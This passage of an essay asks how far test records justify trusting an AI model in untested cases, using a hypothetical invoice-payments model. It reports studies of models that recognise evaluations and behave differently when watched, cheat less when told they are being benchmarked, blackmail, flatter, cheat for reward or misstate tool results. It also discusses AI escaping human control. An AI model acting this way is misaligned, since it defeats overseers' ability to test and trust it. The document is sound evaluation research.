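The director may prefer to know how likely the model is to get through the next batch without an error. To calculate this, she needs a prior, a statement of how probable she thought each failure rate was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, it gives

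*P*(next *m* clean) = ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 10,000 clean invoices, the next one will be fine with a probability of 10,001/10,002. For the next 10,000, the formula becomes (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. For the next million, the chance of no error at all is about 1 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same even odds for running time. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. They admit that the prior behind this result is unrealistic. The uniform prior is also too pessimistic for a working product, since it starts from even odds that the model gets more than half of all invoices wrong.

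A stronger prior gives a very different answer. Suppose the director starts out as confident as if she had already seen a million clean cases. After the test, she gives the next 10,000 invoices a 99 percent chance of being clean. But she would have given any batch of 10,000 about the same chance before the test, so nearly all her confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini make this point with a program that should have an even chance of running for a million hours. If engineers can test it for only 1,000 hours, they can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they already thought it had nearly even odds of doing so. In one of their examples, the prior probability has to be 46 percent.

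Such a prior needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini consider the record of similar products, a simple design, small changes to a trusted design, and mathematical proof as possible sources. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If a developer's ten earlier products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh does is only 11/12. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. A large trained network is not a simple design, so a vendor would have to rely mainly on the record of earlier versions.

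### Why testing alone runs out

Some reliability requirements are far too strict to verify by any feasible test. Butler and Finelli give the example of an aircraft system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell as programmers removed its bugs. By that trend, the program would have met the aircraft requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in a repaired program, or in a payments model that the vendor retrains after an error, depends on a new period without failures.

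The firm could also have several programs check one another. If two models each get one invoice in 1,000 wrong, and their errors are independent, both will get the same invoice wrong only once in a million. But if both misread the same smudged invoices, they could share errors on as many as one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent errors would produce. To show that shared errors are rarer than one in a million, the firm would have to test the pair on millions of invoices, as it would a single system.

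Some software may still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They argue that nobody could have known this before the switches had been in use for years.

The payments model is easier to test than an aircraft, because it handles only a few hundred invoices a week and a copy could process many thousands in a day. Butler and Finelli accept that their argument may not apply to systems that run slowly but can be tested quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testing setup and the check on each answer are correct. If the firm's checking program misses half of all wrong payments, three million trials with no detected errors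 put the upper bound on the true error rate at two in a million instead of one. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them. How much a test can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence someone wants.

### Using only the beliefs one can defend

The director may have good reasons for some confidence in the model without being able to give a probability for every failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for such cases, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain it in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor states only the beliefs she can support. Many priors fit those beliefs, and she uses the one that gives the worst answer to her question.

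Suppose the director can defend only the claim that she is 90 percent sure the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000. Before any test, the chance that 10,000 invoices go through without an error is then at least 81 percent. After 10,000 trials without a failure, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a minimum of 88 percent for the next 10,000. The prior that produces this minimum puts 90 percent of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and the other 10 percent on about eight in 100,000. The second rate is the worst case because a model with a much higher rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a much lower rate would be less likely to fail afterwards.

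This is clearly better than the even odds that the uniform prior gives, but it depends on the 90 percent figure, which didn't come from the test. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. The prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction for the next 10,000 invoices may not give the most pessimistic bound on the failure rate.

A record without failures is harder to interpret when the tests may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if the tests may be correlated and the assessor always takes the most cautious view,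 more tests without failure can eventually lower her confidence. One possible explanation is that a very long series of successes may show that successes come in streaks, which can end.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three counts every correct decision equally. But a model that would hold a doubtful invoice 999 times in 1,000 is safer than one that would hold it 600 times in 1,000, even if both held it in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this difference by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behavior. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

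The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores the theory leads them to expect roughly a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. On this line, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017, or one in 60.

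To test the extreme-value method, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72 percent of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It forecast too low a risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

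Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking and similar answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts had smaller errors, but such answers may not match what a model does when it acts.

The method gets more out of a small test than the rule of three because it assumes that the line continues beyond the data. That assumption is reasonable if the worst failures are more extreme versions of near-failures already in the sample, but much less so if a rare failure has its own cause, such as a trigger phrase that appears in one query in a million. With only ten scores, another sample could also give a different line. The larger sets came from the same source as the small ones and were at most 1,000 times their size. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt.

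### Predicted and observed rates in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, compared forecasts with what happened in real use. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rate in these replies was the forecast, and after release they applied the same grading to real conversations. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

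| Misbehavior | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

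Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the simulation's forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's, but its average score was no better. It was more useful in the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, and was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of them.

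Williams and colleagues registered one set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved their method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes. The worst forecast, for the calculator trick, was too low by a factor of 21. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

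A vendor could replay a firm's past invoices in the same way. If the replay predicted one wrong payment in 5,000 and the true rate were five times that, the model would still be within the license's limit of one in 1,000. At 21 times the predicted rate, it would make about four wrong payments in 1,000.

Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. New kinds of failure are even harder to find, because someone has to notice them. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 29 in a million. If a single instance were enough, the rule of three would lower that limit to about four in a million.

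## What the record shows about cases unlike any tested

Suppose that once in every 100,000 payments, the bank's system breaks down after receiving the payment order but before confirming it. The ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and a model that keeps trying until it gets a confirmation may pay the same supplier dozens of times. The chance that 10,000 randomly drawn test cases include no such breakdown is

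(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

A test of 10,000 decisions contains no breakdowns about 90 percent of the time. When that happens, the model's record is the same whether it would handle every breakdown well or fail at every one. If the finance director starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely, 10,000 correct decisions raise her confidence that the model handles breakdowns well from 50 percent to only about 52.5 percent.

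The model's average error rate would not reveal the problem either, because failing at every breakdown adds only one failure per 100,000 invoices, a hundredth of what the firm's license allows. At 400 invoices a week, the firm would meet a breakdown about once in five years, but a vendor with 1,000 such customers would see four a week. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, the firm would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one breakdown.

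A novel case differs from every tested case in a way that may change the model's behavior. A random test could have turned up a breakdown, but it could not have turned up some novel cases, because nothing like them existed when the firm ran its test. The director can learn something about novel cases from the record only if she can connect them to the cases she tested.

### Which regularities carry over

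The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a record by itself doesn't determine what to expect next. He invented the word "grue" to describe an emerald that is either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first one examined afterwards will be green, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

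The payments record has the same problem. It fits equally well with "the model pays what the firm owes" and "the model pays what the firm owes in every kind of case tested before January, and whatever anyone asks for in every other kind".

Goodman's problem resembles Kripke's quus, but Kripke's skeptic doubts that there is any fact about what the woman meant by "plus". Goodman accepts that the next emerald has a definite color and asks why the evidence supports one prediction over the other. Someone who reads "aligned" as a license could set Kripke's doubt aside, because that reading needs no fact about the model's goal, but would still have to answer Goodman, because a license is a prediction.

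The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would need the date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that we should prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. That favors "green", but it doesn't help much with "aligned", which people have applied to trained models for only a few years. People have used "honest" and "careful" for much longer, but to predict what other people will do.

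*A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), by the philosopher of science John Norton, argues that whether an induction is good depends on facts about its subject, not on a general rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of one chemical element nearly always share a melting point. The same inference about wax would be a mistake, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

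At present, "language model that passed this test" is more like "wax", a category whose samples can melt at different temperatures, so that testing one is a poor guide to the others. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. The networks that added short numbers almost perfectly but failed on longer ones show how badly a good record can mislead.

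Critics of Norton object that the facts supporting an induction need inductive support themselves, and so do the facts supporting those. That may be a serious problem for a theory of all induction, but the director only has to say which fact connects the tested invoices to the untested ones, so that someone can check it.

The director can apply her test results to bank breakdowns only if the model behaves in breakdowns as it did in the cases she tested. Checking this may seem to require already knowing how it behaves in breakdowns, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need the test results. Daniel Steel calls this problem the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. To apply a result about a substance from rats to people, for example, researchers must know that people resemble rats in the relevant respects. But if they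 already knew how the substance affects people, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

Steel thinks researchers can escape the circle by comparing mechanisms instead of outcomes. Aflatoxin, a poison from mold, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Toxicologists can compare how the livers of rats, mice and people process it, concentrating on the steps where the species are likely to differ. Steel judges the rat to be the better guide to people. The comparison requires some knowledge of people, but much less than a trial that gave them the poison would provide. For a trained network, the equivalent would be partial knowledge of how it reaches its decisions.

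### What the non-identifiability theorem assumes

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents this kind of underdetermination as a theorem about models that may respond to signs of testing. A hypothesis about a model is identifiable if every rival hypothesis gives at least one possible test result a different probability. The theorem states conditions under which a test cannot identify the right hypothesis.

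A test *E* covers a finite set of exchanges with the model. Each hypothesis θ specifies a policy, π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the model gives response *a* after the exchange *h* and the signal *z*. The signal can be anything correlated with being in a test, such as unusually tidy formatting. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only the finite set of exchanges, that the policies may depend on the signal, and that there are two hypotheses whose policies agree throughout the tested set and differ somewhere outside it.

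For either hypothesis, the probability of a tested exchange is

*P*_θ(*h*) = ∫ *P*(*z* | *E*) ∏ *P*(*o*ᵢ | exchange so far) π_θ(*a*ᵢ | exchange so far, *o*ᵢ, *z*) d*z*,

where *o*ᵢ is the evaluator's *i*th input and *a*ᵢ is the model's response. The first factor depends only on the test and the second only on how the evaluator chooses inputs, so both are the same whichever hypothesis is true. The third factor is the same because of the third assumption. The two hypotheses therefore give every exchange the same probability, and no method of scoring the results can distinguish them.

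The proof is valid, but the third assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion. If two models would behave identically throughout a test, that test can't tell them apart. Models A and B behaved identically on their first 10,000 invoices without responding to any sign of testing. The proof would also work without the second assumption, but the signal helps explain how a model could behave differently in two cases that look the same to the firm, and why more tests of the same kind might not help.

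Santos-Grueiro acknowledges these limits and does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. The theorem applies to one test at a time, so a different test may separate the hypotheses, as a second copy separates A from B. It also concerns whether the record can identify the correct hypothesis, not how probable each one is. Two hypotheses can fit the record equally well even when one is much more probable, for example because training rarely produces the other.

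A corollary is more informative. It compares a model's behavior in tests and in real use, assuming that the model can respond to the difference only through what it observes:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

Here *V* is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any behavior. *I* is the amount of information in the model's observations about whether it is in a test or real use, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If *I* is zero, every behavior is as likely in real use as in tests. But to guarantee that the rate of wrong payments differs by no more than one in 1,000, *I* would have to be below 0.0000005 nats, which no realistic test is likely to achieve. The formula gives only an upper limit on *V*, though, so a model that could easily recognize a test might still behave the same way in both.

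Santos-Grueiro also simulated agents crossing a grid that contained deadly lava. Guardrails lined the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the later ones. One agent always avoided the lava, and another took a dangerous shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed in 0.009 percent of tests and the second in 0.008 percent. In the later layouts, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48.4 percent. The second agent followed a rule that depended on a cue present in every test, so it did well in testing without any intent to deceive.

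In another experiment, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to give one label when told in its prompt that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was deployed. The model labeled every new request correctly, but when the wording of that statement changed, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases. The experiment shows that a language model can follow such a conditional rule, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

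### When a model can recognize a test

The director can now compare two hypotheses about the payments model. On one, it always behaves well. On the other, it misbehaves only when it takes a case to be real. Suppose she gives the second a probability of 10 percent before testing. Let *q* be the share of tests that such a model would take for real, and *f* its failure rate in those. After *n* tests without a failure, Bayes' rule gives

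*P*(misbehaves when it matters | clean record) = 0.1(1 − *qf*)ⁿ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *qf*)ⁿ].

For 1,000 clean tests, the results are:

| Tests the model takes for real | Failure rate in those tests | Probability of the second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| All | 0.1% | 3.9% |

If the model recognizes every test, the probability stays at 10 percent however many tests are run, because both hypotheses predict a clean record. If it mistakes one test in ten for real use and fails 5 percent of those, a clean record on a thousand tests nearly eliminates the second hypothesis. Testing can therefore be useful even if the model is rarely fooled.

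The last two rows are less encouraging. Suppose the model misbehaves only when given an opportunity that arises in one case out of 1,000. If it treats one test in ten as real, it has about a 90 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it treats every test as real, the chance is still about 37 percent. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, so a hundred copies of one invoice would provide much less evidence than a hundred different invoices.

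The director can't learn *q* by counting successes. She needs a separate measurement of evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

### How well current models recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from evaluations (413) and which from real use (333). They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

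These scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. They also depend on the question. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never classified the exchange as a test when asked about its motivation, but usually did when asked about its origin. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness is probably a collection of partly related phenomena rather than a single property. If so, the director would need a separate value of *q* for each kind of test.

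A model may also recognize a test without acting on that knowledge. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether models respected warnings, the real cases came from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

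The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. According to Infobae, they succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. That gap could reflect differences between the cases, so Hsu and Arnesen intervened on what the models were told. Stating that the model was in an evaluation made no significant difference, while stating a correct or incorrect objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, but the result is a good reason not to assume that models always look safer than they are when they recognize a test.

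Other results are more worrying. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models often behave more safely when they say they are being evaluated, but that the effect of changing a model's awareness varies in size and direction.

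Anthropic has also looked for test awareness inside its models. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a judge decides, for each audit transcript, whether internal signs of this awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model. The judge found a connection in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that these figures don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is reasonable, because the director would need both facts to correct a test result.

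Counting the tests in which a model never mentions being tested would give her an upper limit on *q* but no lower limit. In Hsu and Arnesen's data, those tests make up between 16 and 43 percent of cases. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

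More realistic tests can raise *q*. When developers replay real conversations with a new model, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, the rate of test awareness comes close to the rate in real use, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). This helps less with novel cases, which matter most here, because developers can replay only what has already happened. They have to invent novel cases, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that newer models spot artificial tests more easily.

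### Options too dangerous to test

Some novel cases are too dangerous to test realistically. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". It arises when advanced AI systems have options that could let them escape human control, and people rely on the systems to reject those options. Testing a system with a real option of this kind is unsafe because, if the system takes it, there may be no second attempt. Developers have to train and test the system on safe inputs and get good behavior on dangerous ones the first time.

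The firm has a much smaller version of this problem. If the director wants to know what the model would do with unlimited access to an account holding $3 million, she can test it on a copy with fake money, but the model may recognize the copy. Giving it the real account would no longer be a test, because the model could lose or misuse real money.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is inherently hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon on the first attempt. And an AI system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, which may be far fewer than the conceivable ones.

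However, both examples depend on background facts of the sort Norton describes, and nobody knows nearly as much about a new language model. Carlsmith knows a great deal about people in general and about Bob. The engineers understood the physics and had rehearsed most of the mission, partly through a flight two months earlier that took a lander to within about 15 kilometers of the moon's surface.

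Carlsmith lists five difficulties that make the problem harder for advanced AI. Evaluators may misjudge a system's behavior even on safe inputs. Developers may be unable to produce the behavior they want, or may lack suitable inputs, such as enough tasks that take months to complete. The system may work against the tests, and its internal processes are hard to understand. As systems become more capable, more situations give them dangerous options, so fewer inputs are safe to test. Good behavior on the first dangerous inputs a system meets is meaningful evidence for the method that produced the system, but each new set of dangerous inputs is another first attempt.

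But he also cautions that we don't yet know which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behavior, and that a system that sometimes cheats on its tasks may never try to take over the world. So a director who finds one wrong payment shouldn't conclude that the model would empty the account.

### What can extend the warrant

There can still be some justification for predictions about new cases, and one way to get it is to choose tests that a rival hypothesis would probably fail. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe when the claim would probably have failed it if false. By that standard, fifty duplicate invoices would be a far more severe test of the claim that the model pays debts than the firm's 2,000 old invoices were.

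Carlsmith notes that researchers can test AI systems far more thoroughly than they can test people. They can try a huge variety of inputs at computer speed, and when something goes wrong, they can vary one feature at a time to find the cause. But the tests have to let the model act. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) warns that audits based on fixed candidate answers can miss failures that appear only when a model produces its own answers.

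For predicting how a model will handle an untested kind of case, the number of kinds tested matters more than the number of cases. Suppose the firm thinks of 20 kinds of case that the vendor left out of training, tests 500 invoices of each kind, and finds no failures. For predicting how the model will handle a twenty-first kind, the firm has closer to 20 trials than 10,000. Starting from the uniform prior, the chance that the model also handles the next kind is 21/22, or about 95 percent, and testing more invoices of the same 20 kinds would hardly change it. That figure assumes that the next kind is like a random draw from the same source as the others, but a kind that nobody thought of may well be more unusual than the 20 the firm tested.

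There is some evidence that well-chosen tests predict how a model behaves outside the tests. After several incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it observed, and it reports that improving performance on them led to safer behavior in real use. But this is OpenAI's own account, and tests built from past incidents mainly provide evidence about similar incidents.

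The firm can also raise the stakes gradually. Suppose it raises the model's payment limit tenfold six times, from $10 to $10 million, and watches the model for a while at each level. The director thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model starts misbehaving at one of these steps, and she considers each step equally likely. The chance of trouble at the first step is then about 1.7 percent. If the model gets through five steps without misbehaving, the chance that it will misbehave at all falls from 10 percent to 1.8 percent. But all of that 1.8 percent falls on the last step, so the step to $10 million is slightly more likely to go wrong than the first step was.

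Raising the limit gradually therefore reassures the director about the whole range without making the next increase any safer. Its main benefit is that the firm may discover the problem while the limit is still $1,000. It helps less with Carlsmith's problem, where one of the steps may be irreversible.

Knowledge of how a model was trained can provide the kind of background fact that Norton asks for. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how idealized Bayesian learners choose between solutions. For *n* training examples, the theory gives a solution the approximate cost

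*n*ℓ + λ log *n*,

where ℓ is its average error per example and λ is a measure of its complexity. The learner favors the solution with the lower cost.

Suppose the debt goal has a λ that is 1 higher than that of the order-matching goal. If the training data contain no second copies, both goals fit equally well and ℓ is the same. After 10,000 examples, the theory favors order matching by roughly 10,000 to 1, and more examples of the same kind worsen the debt goal's odds. But if second copies are common enough to add 0.001 to the average error of order matching, the debt goal becomes more likely after about 9,100 examples. So a vendor that can show how many second copies the training included gives the director a reason to expect one behavior over the other. That reason isn't conclusive, because training real networks doesn't always produce the solutions that the theory favors.

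Outsiders rarely see such evidence, but this may be changing. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Among them, Apollo Research will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyze the models' internals.

### Using evidence from inside the model

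Internal evidence corresponds to Steel's comparison of livers. If researchers know which internal steps lead to a payment, they can check whether those steps would work in a new case without waiting for the case to arise. A signal that just happens to accompany correct payments is not enough for this check.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for treating an internal state as a genuine representation. In the payments model, a representation of debt would be accurate if it usually matched what the firm owed. It would be coherent if rewording an invoice did not change it, and uniform if researchers could read it in the same way for every kind of supplier. The model would also have to use the representation, so that changing it changed the payment.

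Reliance depends most on whether a model's internal representations affect its behavior, and researchers can test this by intervening on them. Zare cites experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which altering representations of emotion concepts changed how often the model blackmailed people, flattered them or cheated to earn reward. But Zare also argues that alignment requires evidence that a model's dispositions stay stable when conditions and incentives change, and an intervention on familiar cases doesn't provide that evidence.

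Researchers can also intervene on evaluation awareness. A forum thread by Ivanov quotes Anthropic's report on a Claude model, in which suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behavior. Suppressing other such representations, or making random changes as controls, had much smaller effects. The result suggests that the model's ordinary test scores were somewhat too good. In the calculation above, a successful intervention raises *q*, so each clean test counts for more, but researchers can't be sure that they have suppressed all of a model's awareness.

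Someone who holds the license reading may seem to abandon it by citing evidence from inside the model. If "aligned" is only a license to predict and rely on a model, it is odd that the best reasons for granting that license come from there.

The usual answer separates what a claim is about from the evidence for it. An engineer may X-ray a bridge's welds before setting a weight limit of ten tons, but the limit is a claim about how much the bridge can carry. If the bridge collapses under eight tons, the limit was wrong, however good the X-rays looked. The limit can also be correct when the engineer had poor grounds for it, as when the welds are cracked but other parts of the bridge can safely carry ten tons. Similarly, the director can cite a debt representation as evidence that the model will hold second copies, but her license still fails if the model pays one.

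This answer works for the content of the license, but even on the license reading, the director can't rely on the model in a novel case and stay neutral about what is inside it. She has to believe that the mechanism the researchers found will operate there too. If the mechanism turns out not to exist, she must withdraw the license even if every payment so far has been correct. The further a license extends beyond tested cases, the more its justification depends on beliefs about what is inside the model.

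But these facts need not be about goals. The director may need to know that an unconfirmed payment makes the model check with the bank before trying again. This is a design-stance claim about how the model works, and it could be true whether or not the model wants to pay what the firm owes. Researchers can look for the mechanism and interfere with it, so she does not have to infer the claim from the model's success, as in the no-miracles argument. The inner-fact reading requires a further inference, from mechanisms like this one to a single goal they all serve, but the director can rely on the model during a bank breakdown without making that inference.

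Part of Steel's circle remains. A mechanism that researchers studied on ordinary invoices may work differently during a breakdown, and they have to find out whether it does. They can at least investigate this without putting money at risk, by simulating a missing confirmation and watching the relevant part of the network.

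## How the cost of error sets the evidence needed

Suppose the simulated breakdowns go well, and the finance director has to decide whether she has enough evidence. Her 10,000 trials without an error put a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0003 on the model's error rate for ordinary invoices. That bound is more than good enough for a model that sorts invoices into folders, but not for one that could empty an account holding $3 million, because a mistake would cost far more.

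### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the director's problem whenever they accept a hypothesis. He first set aside some weaker arguments for the view that science involves value judgments. Someone has to decide which problems to study, but that decision comes before the research. Scientists have prejudices, but they can try to keep them out of their work. His own argument has four premises:

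1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He says we would need to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

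Statisticians make a similar choice when they pick a significance level. A level of 5 percent means accepting a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. Rudner quotes a textbook that calls the usual levels a matter of established practice. The director's bound also depends on a conventional level, 95 percent confidence. If she wanted 99.9 percent, her 10,000 trials would give a bound of about 0.0007.

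The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so either verdict on the hypothesis may be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist report only a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide for themselves. A vendor that followed this advice would publish its model's failure rates and stop calling the model aligned.

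Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept that hypothesis than any other, but admitted that the objection was weighty.

The payments test gives Rudner some support. Anyone who reports the bound of 0.0003 accepts that the 10,000 trials were independent. If shared supplier templates reduce them to 200 independent trials, the bound is 0.015, 50 times as high. How carefully the vendor should check for this depends on what customers will do with the number. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

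Jeffrey's advice is still useful because customers with different amounts at stake can do more with a failure rate and a list of the assumptions behind it than with the word "aligned".

### Believing without relying

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the fourth premise. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960), he argued that scientists accept hypotheses and can do so without bringing in their own values. According to Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Levi's central criticism of Rudner is that someone can accept a hypothesis without choosing to act on it for any particular purpose.

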